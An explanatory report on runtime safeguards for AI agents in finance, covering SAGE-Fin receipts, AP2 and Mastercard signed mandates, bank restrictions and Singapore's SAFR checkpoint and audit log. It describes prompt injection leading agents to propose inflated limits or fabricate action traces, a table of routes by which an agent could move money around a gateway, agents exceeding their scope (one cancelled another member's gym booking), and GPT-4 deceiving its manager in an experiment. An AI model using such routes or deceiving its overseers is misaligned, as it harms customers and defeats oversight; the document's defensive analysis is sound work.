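3. A controller decides how much the agent may do, given the debt and the current state of the market and the account.
4. If the action is within that limit, the system issues a receipt. In SAGE-Fin a receipt is a permission given before the action, not a proof of payment afterwards. It covers one exact message to one client, for a set time and under stated conditions.
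5. When the agent tries to send the message, the program that delivers it, called an adapter, builds the candidate again from current information and checks the receipt against it.
6. After an action, the system compares the outcome with what the receipt allowed. If a trade went through at a much worse price than permitted, the controller restricts similar trades until someone clears the incident.

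| Time | Event | Receipt |
|---|---|---|
| 11:50 | The agent proposes to promise a $400 fee | Issued, on condition that the same fee schedule still applies |
| 12:00 | The promotion ends | The condition is now false |
| 12:05 | The agent tries to send the promise | The adapter refuses it |

The adapter would also refuse the message if the agent changed $400 to $40 or sent it to another client. The receipt contains a hash of the approved message, a short code calculated from the text that almost certainly changes if the text does. After a refusal, the agent can't send a vaguer answer instead, because that answer needs its own permission.

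For trades, the controller uses five levels: blocked, diagnostic information, educational information, a simulated trade and a small live trade. It calculates up to four separate limits and applies the lowest:

allowed level = min(type of request, evidence, current state, market stress).

Suppose the agent has a current price but no estimate of slippage, the gap between the expected price and the price the trade gets. The evidence limit then allows at most a simulated trade, even if the market signal is promising.

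Only three types of receipt permit an effect: one for sending a response, one for executing a trade and one for putting a risk policy into force. Each adapter accepts only its own type. Other receipts only record progress, such as a reserved budget or a passed test. In one demonstration, the prototype reserved a budget for a live trade in Apple shares but refused the trade at the final check, partly because its evidence was stale.

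### What the proof assumes

Tang and colleagues prove a property they call non-amplification. In any finite sequence of proposals, new evidence, receipts, market changes and actions, an action can take effect only if the system has already issued a receipt of the right type for exactly that action, and the receipt is still valid when the adapter uses it. An agent can therefore collect any number of documents and progress receipts without gaining the power to act.

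The proof adds one event at a time. An event that is not an action has no effect, and an action must have passed the adapter's check, which requires a valid receipt. The result follows almost directly from complete mediation, so it does not cover an agent that can send messages or orders without going through an adapter.

The proof also assumes that the code building the candidates, the evidence sources, the clocks, the data feeds and the receipt issuer all work correctly. That requires trusting far more than a payment gateway that compares two numbers does. The code that builds the candidates is probably the riskiest part, because it has to recognise that "you'll pay about $400" is a fee quote. If it classifies the sentence as general information, the adapter will look for the wrong evidence. The researchers did not test how accurately a live system would extract such facts from real conversations.

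The prototype also does not record which receipts an agent has already used, so an agent can reuse a receipt for the same action while the receipt remains valid. This matters more for payments than for messages, because a repeated $40,000 payment costs the firm another $40,000. To prevent reuse, the adapter would have to mark the receipt as spent in the same indivisible step that accepts it.

### How strong the evidence is

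The researchers built a catalogue of 616 test cases, each with an expected decision. Code generated 576 of them by combining factors such as stale evidence, market stress and position size. The researchers ran five sets of rules on every case, and all 3,080 resulting decisions matched the expected ones. A working prototype then made the same decision as the full SAGE-Fin rules in all 616 cases, and 22 automated tests of selected functions passed.

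Tang and colleagues say these results show conformance, meaning that the software follows its specification, but do not independently measure its safety accuracy. The same team wrote the rules, the test cases and the expected answers, so a mistake in a rule could be repeated in the answer used to check it.

Comparing the sets of rules shows what the second check adds. The full rules reject 587 of the cases. A version that checked receipts only when issuing them approved 61 of those 587, and a fixed checklist approved 294. These numbers depend on which cases the researchers wrote, so they don't estimate how often either version would fail in a real firm.

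The paper also reports three failures from the customer-service system that SAGE-Fin replaced:

- The agent repeated an answer about resetting identity verification, although the conversation had moved on and the answer had not solved the customer's problem.
- It quoted a fee from a general schedule to a customer whose account had a different tier.
- It continued with a request from a restricted jurisdiction without the information it needed to pass the case to the right person.

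A second analyst confirmed that the old system had caught none of the three. These cases show that such failures happen, but not how often, because they are the only ones the researchers had permission to publish. SAGE-Fin never processed these cases, and the researchers worked out afterwards what its rules would have required.

The part of SAGE-Fin that checks responses later handled real customer requests at an unnamed digital-asset platform. A team separate from the developers reviewed it and judged it very useful. The researchers could publish only that general conclusion, not how many bad messages the checker stopped or how many good ones it blocked. The parts that govern trades and risk policies have run only as prototypes.

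### A customer's limits in a signed file

SAGE-Fin requires a firm to control the software through which its agents act. A firm does not have this control over an agent that a customer brings from another company. It cannot inspect that agent's instructions or put a gateway inside it, and it may not know what the customer asked the agent to do.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) deals with this by sending the customer's limits along with the payment. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure login. In AP2, a mandate is a digitally signed file. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the private key signed that exact file.

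AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers what it may pay and goes to the credential provider, the party that supplies the card or account details. Each can be open, meaning it sets limits but doesn't specify a final purchase, or closed, meaning it is tied to one transaction.

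AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes an example with a limit of $200.00 and a payment of $199.00. If the purchase is a pair of shoes, it works like this:

1. The agent drafts open mandates for one pair of the chosen shoes, from one merchant, for at most $200. The mandates expire after an hour and name the agent's own public key.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code without a language model, shows the drafts to the customer and produces the signed mandates once the customer approves.
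3. The merchant offers the shoes for $199 and signs the checkout, which lists the goods and the price.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that checkout with its own key.
5. The credential provider verifies the signatures, the amount and the payee, and then releases the payment details.
6. The merchant verifies the Checkout Mandate, and its payment processor confirms that the payment details are valid for this checkout.

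The closed Payment Mandate contains a hash of the checkout, so someone who steals it cannot use it to pay for something else. A customer who is present for the final $199 purchase can skip the open mandates and approve it directly.

The rules require ordinary code to make these checks, even at a firm that otherwise uses AI agents. The checks also fail closed, because AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires a verifier to treat a check as failed if it does not recognise a limit. The parties that hold the goods and the money apply these hard controls, so the $200 limit does not depend on the agent's developer being trustworthy.

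AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. Planted text might lead the agent to choose a bad pair of shoes, but the limits in the signed mandate cap what the customer can lose.

A compromised agent could still sign two closed mandates under the same open one and spend $398 on two pairs. AP2 forbids this, but mainly by requiring the agent not to sign again unless it receives proof that the first attempt failed. Credential providers, card networks and payment processors may reject overlapping mandates but do not have to. Since the agent may be compromised, a firm that wants a guarantee should make its credential provider record each single-use mandate and refuse a second payment.

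Even a simple limit can be misread. AP2 defines the amount limit in whole cents, but one of its examples gives the limit as 100.50. A program that reads this figure as dollars would allow 100 times as much as one that reads it as cents. Citigroup's trader made a similar mistake by typing a dollar amount into a field for units.

### Mastercard's three layers

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft specification, uses a similar chain of signatures and gives each link a different lifetime.

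| Layer | Who signs | What it contains | Approximate lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential provider | The customer's identity and public key | One year |
| 2 | Customer | Limits for the agent | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3 | Agent | The final purchase and payment | Five minutes |

Each layer specifies the key that must sign the next, so a verifier can trace the agent's purchase back to the customer. If the customer approves the final purchase in person, the third layer is unnecessary and the second is valid for about 15 minutes. The agent's signature comes in two parts, one for the payment network and one for the merchant, so each receives only the details it needs.

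The five-minute lifetime makes it hard to use an old purchase approval. The customer's limits can last a month, though, and in that time the customer may lose a job or buy the item elsewhere.

Verifiable Intent also separates limits that a program can enforce (amounts, payees and merchants) from descriptions that only provide context (product names, brands, colours and sizes). In one example from the specification, a user asks for a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse. A program can reject a $310 order or an order from another shop, but the limits on amount and merchant will not stop the agent from buying a racket in the wrong size for $280.

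### What a valid signature proves

| Question | What valid mandates establish |
|---|---|
| Did anyone change the limits after signing? | No, because a change would make the signature invalid |
| Does the payment belong to this purchase? | Yes, because the payment contains a hash of the checkout |
| Did the customer approve the limits? | Yes, if the approval screen worked properly and nobody else used the customer's key |
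| Did the customer understand them? | Nothing |
| Was the purchase a good one? | Only that it was within the limits |
| Will the goods arrive? | Nothing |

The third answer depends on whom the verifier trusts. In one of AP2's two models, an outside issuer, which could be a bank, vouches for the screen on which the customer approves mandates. In the other, the company that provides the agent runs the screen and signs the mandate itself, so the verifier has to take that company's word that the customer agreed. In a dispute, the company may have a reason to defend its own records. AP2 requires the company to keep the signing key out of the agent's reach.

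In both models the agent writes the mandate that the customer approves. An agent that has misunderstood the request, or followed planted instructions, can propose a limit of $2,000 for a $200 purchase. AP2 relies on the customer to notice the error, but the Citigroup trader confirmed a $196 billion order even though the figure was on the screen. Software could help by setting low default limits and requiring the customer to type in any higher amount.

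A mandate can also remain valid after circumstances have changed. According to an individual proposal submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, Verifiable Intent's limits describe the transaction but not surrounding conditions, such as whether a trading venue is open or the paying account has enough money. The proposal would add such conditions to mandates, which would bring them closer to SAGE-Fin's second check, as long as the verifier has a reliable source for each condition.

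A mandate that covers several purchases, such as one allowing $300 a month for groceries, also needs a shared running total. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, has proposed a shared service through which payment firms could register and look up customers' instructions, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*.

### Banks and outside agents

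On 22 September 2026, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published principles for agents that shop and pay. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026), the principles aim to give customers and merchants choice and control over payments while keeping transactions safe. The banks warned that agents could increase fraud and disputes, that responsibility for losses was unclear, and that dispute procedures left out some parties. In a separate PYMNTS survey, 24% of consumers were willing to let an agent both shop and pay.

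Many customers' agents do not use mandates. They log in with the customer's password, so they have the same powers as the customer, and the bank cannot easily tell them from a person. After Meta launched its Muse assistant in September, several US banks and brokers restricted this kind of access. The table draws on National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026).

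| Firm | Restriction | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Outside agents may not act in customers' accounts | Read-only data through services such as Plaid |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents that try to move clients' money | Is developing connections that share information only |
| Citigroup | Outside agents may not log in or make transactions | Limited read-only data through certain services |
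| Wells Fargo | No outright block, but the customer bears the risk | Agents, though the bank may end their access at any time |

Bank of America is also limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who would be liable for payments they make, and it wants a person to approve money leaving an account (The Paypers, *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts*, 2026).

A ban in a customer agreement is a soft control, because an agent with the right password can still log in unless the bank detects it. Schwab says it blocks 10 to 20 such attempts a week. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* says the October reports do not show widespread unauthorised transfers or losses.

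Banks also have a commercial reason to keep these agents out. US checking accounts pay an average of 0.1%, and an agent could move idle money to accounts that pay over 3%. The Paypers cites an estimate that paying 3% on deposits that now earn nothing would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year. The security concern is real, but it does not justify refusing an agent whose narrow mandate the bank can verify.

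### Who bears a loss

Some banks have answered this question in their customer terms. From January 2027, JPMorgan Chase's agreement will treat everything an agent does as authorised by the customer who gave it access. Wells Fargo's terms, effective from 24 November 2026, do much the same. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports similar changes at Citi, Citizens and PNC, and says customers would bear the loss even if someone hacked the agent. Citi's change covers only other companies' agents, so customers who use its own AI tools take on no extra liability.

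There is less agreement about what the law should do. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) argues that existing law can already assign responsibility, and that what is missing is practical proof of what an agent had authority to do. GLEIF oversees a global system of identifiers for companies, so it has an interest in that answer. The Paypers reports that officials think the law may need to clarify how customers authorise agents and who pays when something goes wrong. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, asks how payment law that requires predictable results can apply to AI systems that do not always behave the same way. AP2 and Verifiable Intent provide evidence for disputes but leave the process for resolving them to others.

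At a panel in Singapore on 19 November, the moderator asked who should pay if an agent books a flight to the wrong airport. The Business Times' *AI agents not something to be ‘let loose’ on customers’ life savings* reports that Mastercard's Asia-Pacific president, Richard Wormald, said liability for online purchases generally falls on the merchant, but that agents may eventually have to bear some of it. He presented Verifiable Intent as a way to help assign liability.

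How much a mandate helps depends on what went wrong. Suppose the customer set a limit of $600 for the flight. If the agent booked one for $650, the signed limit shows that the credential provider should have refused the payment. If the agent booked a $450 flight to the wrong airport and the mandate did not name one, the records show that every signature was valid and every check enforced the limits correctly. They do not settle whether the customer should have been more specific or the agent's developer should pay for the misunderstanding. If the agent used the customer's password, there may be no signed limits, only a record of a successful login.

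A firm that accepts mandates could settle the $650 case in advance by agreeing to cover any payment outside the limits it was supposed to check, which would also give it a financial reason to make those checks reliable. In the wrong-airport case, the agent's developer is usually better placed than the customer to prevent a repeat of the mistake, which is an argument for making developers share such losses. But the banks' new terms apply only between the bank and its customer.

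## Singapore's runtime checkpoint and its audit log

Spending limits, translated policies, running totals and signed mandates protect a firm only if something applies them before the money moves. On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a design for doing this, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) explains that SAFR puts a checkpoint between each decision an agent makes and the system that would carry it out. The checkpoint works much like the treasury agent's gateway, but adds a register of agents and a log designed to reveal any later changes to its entries.

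### An industry proposal

MAS developed SAFR with Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. SAFR is a specification, so each firm has to build or buy its own version.

*SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) summarises three weaknesses that the proposal responds to. Firms test a model before they deploy it and audit the results later, but nothing checks an action when the agent proposes it. When an agent needs a person's decision, the request may arrive as an email or a flag on a dashboard, with no deadline and no record for auditors. Firms have also built their safeguards separately, so one firm's do not work with another's. Boksic writes for Treblle, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells software for monitoring the traffic SAFR would check.

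SAFR is not binding. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of supervisory expectations, and it does not anticipate future guidance. PYMNTS describes MAS as "asking banks" to run these checks, which overstates SAFR's status. On 5 August MAS told Singapore's parliament that agentic AI falls under its broader guidelines on AI risk, which it was still finalising. Those guidelines will set principles rather than fixed technical rules.

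According to MAS, industry members have already applied the framework to agents that carry out routine payments and treasury transactions within set mandates, review documents for wealth managers, and draft client material within approved content limits. The examples came from Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, OCBC and Bank of Singapore, and Manulife, according to Fintech News Singapore. MAS reports benefits such as greater efficiency and faster, more consistent compliance reviews, but Rahmat Lim & Partners' summary, *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026), gives no figures for them. To judge the checkpoint, a firm would need to know how many bad actions it stopped, how many good ones it held up and how often an agent got past it.

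### From envelope to decision

In SAFR, an agent's proposal takes the form of a "governance envelope", a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and what evidence supports the decision. For a payment to Harbour Office Supplies, the envelope might contain the amount, the account, the invoice number, the delivery record that the agent consulted and a sentence explaining why the payment is due. Four components then handle it:

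1. **Agent identity** matches the proposal to an entry in the register of agents. This check comes first, so a proposal from an unregistered agent goes no further.
2. The **controls repository** supplies the rules that apply to the action. They can come from law, the firm's own policies, the terms of a product or a customer's mandate.
3. The **disposition engine** checks the action against those rules and chooses one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe.
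4. The **audit log** records the decision.

The treasury agent's rules require a second approver for payments above $50,000, an approved payee, a delivery record and a daily total of at most $200,000. Suppose the firm has programmed the engine to escalate a payment that lacks a required second approval and to deny a payment that breaks any other rule. One morning, before any other payments have gone out, the agent proposes three payments.

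| Payment | What the engine finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| $6,000 to Harbour Office Supplies, with a delivery record | The payment meets every rule | Auto-execute |
| $60,000 to Harbour Office Supplies, with a delivery record | The amount is above $50,000 and nobody has approved it | Escalate |
| $9,000 to an account that is not on the payee list | The payee is not approved | Deny |

The first payment goes to the bank at once. The second waits for an employee. If the employee approves it two hours later, the engine should run the other checks again, as SAGE-Fin does, before the gateway sends the money. The third payment is not sent, and the agent has to tell whoever requested it that the payee needs approval first.

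Real decisions will often be less clear. Boksic lists five factors that SAFR uses to choose an outcome: whether the firm can reverse the action, how much money is involved, how badly a mistake would affect customers, how sensitive the action is for regulators, and how unusual it is. Some of these are easy to turn into fixed tests, such as the $50,000 threshold for the amount. To judge how unusual a payment is, a firm generally needs a statistical model of past payments. Likewise, the exposure limits in the repository give a definite answer, while the checks on the quality of an agent's evidence often give only a probability.

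A firm that combined all of this into one risk score could lose the guarantee its fixed rules provided. A $60,000 payment to a supplier the firm has used for ten years might get a low score because it looks routine, and go out without a second approver. The engine should instead apply each rule separately and take the strictest result. From strictest to most lenient, the possible results are deny, escalate, observe and auto-execute. A learned monitor can then make an outcome stricter but never more lenient.

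### Actions that go ahead under observation

Under "observe", the action goes ahead and the system flags it for monitoring. If the firm had chosen this outcome for unlisted payees, the $9,000 would have left the account and an employee might have read the flag that evening. "Observe" is a soft control, like the information alerts that Citigroup's trading system sent about 284 large orders without holding any of them.

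The possible loss depends on how much money can leave the account before somebody reads the flags. If staff review them at the end of each day and the engine still enforces the daily limit, flagged payments could reach $200,000 before the review. Without the limit, the whole account balance could be lost.

"Observe" suits actions that the firm can easily undo, such as saving a draft letter. It is also useful for testing a new rule. For example, before holding every payment to a supplier whose bank details changed in the past week, the firm could run that rule under "observe" for a month and count the legitimate payments it would have delayed. But the firm may never switch the rule to "escalate" after the trial. A report that a payment "passed through SAFR" should therefore include the outcome, because the phrase alone does not show that anything could have stopped the payment.

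### What agent identity establishes

The first component identifies the agent making each request so that the firm can apply the right rules. The treasury agent may send payments, for example, but an agent that answers clients' questions should not be able to. To tell them apart, the firm must give each agent its own credential, such as a private key for signing requests. Boksic points out that a register doesn't help if two agents, or an agent and a developer running tests, look identical in the traffic. This is a practical obstacle for firms whose agents share broad service accounts, as the agents in Guda and colleagues' lending deployment did.

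A valid identity does not show that the agent is working properly. An agent still has the right key and passes the check after it follows an instruction planted in an invoice, or after its developer replaces its model. The firm can deal with replaced models by recording the agent's model, instructions and tools in the register and suspending the entry whenever one of them changes, until somebody has reviewed the new version.

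Agents that belong to customers are harder to register because the bank does not build or run them. On 19 November 2026, MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, announced plans for a "Know Your Agent" protocol that would help a financial firm establish an outside agent's identity, authority and mandate before deciding what it may do. The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* also reports that he advised against giving personal agents financial account login details, since there is not yet enough assurance that this is safe. An agent that logs in this way would also bypass the protocol.

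MAS also plans a sandbox, a controlled trial in which agents will handle corporate treasury work and payments. A company might let its agent monitor cash and upcoming bills and decide when to move money. The company would set the agent's mandate, and the participating banks would set their own controls and the terms on which they accept each instruction. A payment would therefore have two enforcement points, one of them outside the company's control. The Straits Times' *S'pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime, improve SME financing* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said institutions and enterprises remain accountable for what agents do on their behalf.

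### Routes around the checkpoint

SAFR's central claim, as Baker McKenzie summarises it, is that an agent's action is executed only if the agent has declared it and the checkpoint has authorised and assessed it. This is complete mediation, the first of Anderson's conditions for a reference monitor. Whether the claim holds at a particular firm depends on how the firm has connected the agent to other systems, so publishing a specification cannot guarantee it.

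Firms can install the checkpoint in two ways, according to Fintech News Singapore. With native integration, the agent itself produces the governance record before each proposed action. With a gateway, a separate program intercepts the calls that an existing agent sends to other systems.

Native integration gives the engine more information, because the envelope can include the agent's evidence and reasons. But if a bug makes the agent skip the envelope, the payment may go straight to the bank. To prevent this, the payment system must refuse every request without the checkpoint's approval. A gateway intercepts the call even if the agent has declared nothing, and it reads the actual payee and amount, but it may have less information about the reasons for the payment. A firm can use both, with the gateway comparing the agent's envelope with the call.

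The treasury agent could also have several ways to move money without a proper check at the gateway.

| What the agent has | How money could leave without a proper check | How the firm can close the route |
|---|---|---|
| The bank password or key | The agent calls the bank directly | Give the credentials only to the gateway |
| The ability to run code with internet access | The code finds another credential in the firm's files and uses it | Block all network traffic except to the gateway, and remove the credentials |
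| A payroll tool | The agent adds the payee as an employee | Put the payroll tool behind the gateway |
| Permission to edit supplier records | The agent changes an approved supplier's account number, and the gateway then allows the payment | Make the edit an action that needs approval |
| An email account | An employee pays the invoice because the agent asked | Apply the same limits to payments by staff |

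The fourth route is easy to overlook because the payment goes through the checkpoint. Rajah & Tann Asia describes the engine as evaluating each "in-scope" action, so a firm using the engine has to decide which actions are in scope. If it includes payments but leaves out changes to supplier records, the payee list is unprotected.

Forgotten systems are another risk. Boksic reports that 17% of the endpoints (addresses where software accepts requests) in Treblle's data were live but received no legitimate traffic. The figure comes from one vendor's customers and may not hold for banks, but Knight Capital's Power Peg shows how much damage an unused function can do once activated. An old payment interface that still accepts the firm's credentials is a route around the gateway, even if no current employee remembers it.

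SC Media's *The API was built for applications* reports that AI agents sometimes acted outside their permitted scope in 2026 tests. A firm should therefore assume that an agent will eventually try any route the firm leaves open. SC Media also describes a real case in which a man in Melbourne asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The gym's booking system did not check whether a caller was allowed to cancel other members' bookings, so the agent cancelled the booking of the person ahead of him and could not restore it. The gym had no control over the agent and could have stopped the cancellation only in its own booking system. A bank that deals with customers' agents is in the same position.

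The usual way to close these routes is to give an agent only the access that its task requires. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for information and media technology, similarly suggests that organisations in every sector limit agents' access to tools and outside systems at the planning stage. JPMorganChase, one of SAFR's developers, told the Financial Stability Board that it was adapting its own controls to include minimal access rights for each agent and enforcement while the agent runs.

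Once the firm has closed the routes, it can guarantee that no payment by the agent leaves the account without an assessment. This guarantee depends on three assumptions: only the gateway can reach the bank, the payment system accepts the agent's payments only from the gateway, and the gateway sends exactly the payment that the engine assessed. Engineers can test the first two by trying to send the bank payments from the agent's own environment without the gateway, all of which should fail.

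The firm can also compare the bank's statement with the gateway's records each day. If the gateway sent 130 payments and the statement shows 131, one payment bypassed the gateway. The firm finds this out only after the money has gone, but the check uses the bank's records, which the agent cannot edit.

### A log that reveals changes

SAFR's audit log is append-only, so people can add entries but not edit or remove old ones. It is also tamper-evident, so if someone does alter it, the change should be detectable. According to Boksic, each entry contains the envelope as the agent submitted it, the mandate that applied, the rules the engine used, the outcome and the basis for it, and how long each stage took.

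Engineers commonly make a log tamper-evident with a hash chain. Each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, the same kind of code that ties a SAGE-Fin receipt to one exact message. If *e*ₙ is the content of entry *n*, and *h*ₙ₋₁ is the hash of the previous entry, the hash of entry *n* is

*h*ₙ = *H*(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁),

where *H* is a public formula such as SHA-256 that anyone can run. The three treasury payments might produce the following log. The hashes here are invented and shortened to four characters, whereas a SHA-256 hash usually appears as 64.

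| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6,000 to Harbour Office Supplies, auto-executed | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | $60,000 to Harbour Office Supplies, approved by employee 12 after escalation | 7c1e | b940 |
| 3 | $9,000 to an unlisted account, denied | b940 | 2fd3 |

Suppose employee 12 should not have approved the $60,000 payment, and somebody later changes entry 2 to say that employee 15 approved it. An auditor who recalculates the hash of entry 2 gets 51aa. Entry 3 still contains the original hash, b940, so the auditor knows that something before entry 3 has changed.

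A more careful forger can repair the chain. The formula is public, so anyone who can rewrite the whole log can replace b940 with 51aa in entry 3 and then recalculate that entry's hash.

| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the forger rewrites the log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | b940 | 51aa |
| 3 | 2fd3 | 8e07 |

Every link in the rewritten log matches, so an auditor who has only that log will find nothing wrong. But if the auditor received the hash 2fd3 on the day of the payments, they will notice that the log's last hash is now 8e07. The firm therefore has to send the latest hash regularly to someone whom the people running the log cannot overrule, such as an outside auditor. The hash does not disclose the entries, so the firm can share it without revealing client data.

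The outside copy also reveals missing entries at the end of the log. If somebody deletes entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain, but that chain ends in b940 instead of 2fd3.

New entries remain unprotected until the firm next sends the hash. If it sends the hash every evening, a forger can still rewrite that afternoon's entries before it goes out. Sending the hash more often also makes it easier to locate tampering. If Monday's hash still matches and Tuesday's does not, the first change is in Tuesday's entries. The firm also needs a backup, because the hash cannot restore the original text.

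Boksic reports that SAFR calls for the log to be independent of anyone with an interest in how events are later described. A firm that keeps its own log has such an interest when a client disputes a payment. Keeping a copy of the hash outside the firm reduces the problem, because the firm can no longer rewrite the record once the dispute begins.

### What a complete and honest log needs

A hash chain guarantees that an auditor can detect a change to a recorded entry, as long as the hash formula is sound and the outside copy is genuine. It does not prevent a bad payment. If the firm had chosen "observe" for the $9,000 payment, the money would have gone to the wrong account and the log would have recorded it accurately.

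The chain also doesn't reveal an action that nobody recorded. A payment that bypasses the gateway leaves no entry, and the remaining entries still fit together. For payments that pass through the gateway, the firm can prevent missing entries by having the gateway write an entry before it sends each payment and refuse the payment if it cannot write. Every payment it sends will then have an entry, even if the software crashes a moment later. The gateway should add another entry when the bank replies, because permission to send $6,000 does not prove that the money left.

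False information can enter the log too. If a warehouse employee records a delivery that never arrived, the chain will protect that record as well as a true one. A particular weakness is the envelope's "action trace", the agent's own account of the tools it called, the data it retrieved and the checks it performed. According to Boksic, the white paper acknowledges that a sophisticated attack can make the agent submit an invented but internally consistent trace. For example, a planted instruction might lead the treasury agent to report that it had consulted a delivery record when it had not.

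The remedy is to take as much of the trace as possible from other systems. The gateway can list the tool calls that passed through it, and the delivery database can record who opened which file. If the agent's trace includes a lookup that the database never received, the engine can refuse the payment.

No other system can confirm the agent's reasons in this way. The envelope may include an explanation that the agent chose to pay today because the invoice was overdue. The model wrote that explanation, and it may not describe the process that led to the payment. GPT-4's false explanation to its manager in the insider-trading experiment was an extreme case, but a stated reason can also be wrong without any intent to deceive. Auditors can check the stated reason against the invoice, but they should not treat it as a record of how the model reached its decision.

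Rerunning the agent is not a reliable way to reproduce a past decision or its record either. In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Han (2026) compared repeated agent runs and found that no execution record repeated in any configuration. The most advanced model repeated its final actions more often than the others, but its records were no more repeatable. In a separate study, two versions of an ordinary credit model each gave the same answer every time, yet the current version could not reproduce a decision made by the earlier one.

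To explain a refused loan two years later, a firm has to keep what the system received and produced at the time. For an ordinary credit model, keeping the old version and its inputs may be enough to repeat the decision. For an agent, the firm also needs the model's outputs, the documents it read and the results its tools returned, because a new run may take different steps.

### Other ways to keep and share records

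The SEC's Rule 17a-4 already requires US brokers to protect their records. As ssavitt explains in *The Blueprint Already Exists*, the rule sets out which records a broker must keep, in what form and for how long. For electronic records, it traditionally required storage that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since a 2022 amendment, brokers may instead use a system that keeps a complete, time-stamped trail of changes and deletions from which they can recreate the original record.

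Unerasable storage is meant to prevent changes to a record, while an audit trail permits changes but preserves the earlier version. A hash chain with an outside copy reveals changes even if the people who run the storage get around its protections. The small broker could combine the two by keeping a hash chain inside unerasable storage.

A design for German-speaking markets uses a distributed ledger, a record that several organisations each hold and update under shared rules. A firm could rewrite an old entry only if enough of the other organisations accepted the change. The ledger serves the same purpose as sending a hash to an auditor but relies less on any one outsider. It also adds cost and can conflict with EU data protection law, which in Germany and Austria sometimes gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Erasure is difficult if several organisations hold permanent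 copies. A firm can reduce this problem by keeping the entries in its own systems and putting only the hashes on the ledger.

Agent Reliability Profiles, which date from October 2026, describe a deployment's limits to people outside the firm before anything goes wrong. For the treasury agent, a profile might state that the agent cannot pay an unlisted account or send more than $50,000 without a second approver. A client or a bank could use this to decide how far to trust the agent, but the profile is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. An outside auditor could supply some of that evidence by searching the log for large payments without an approval and repeating the firm's tests for ways to bypass the gateway.
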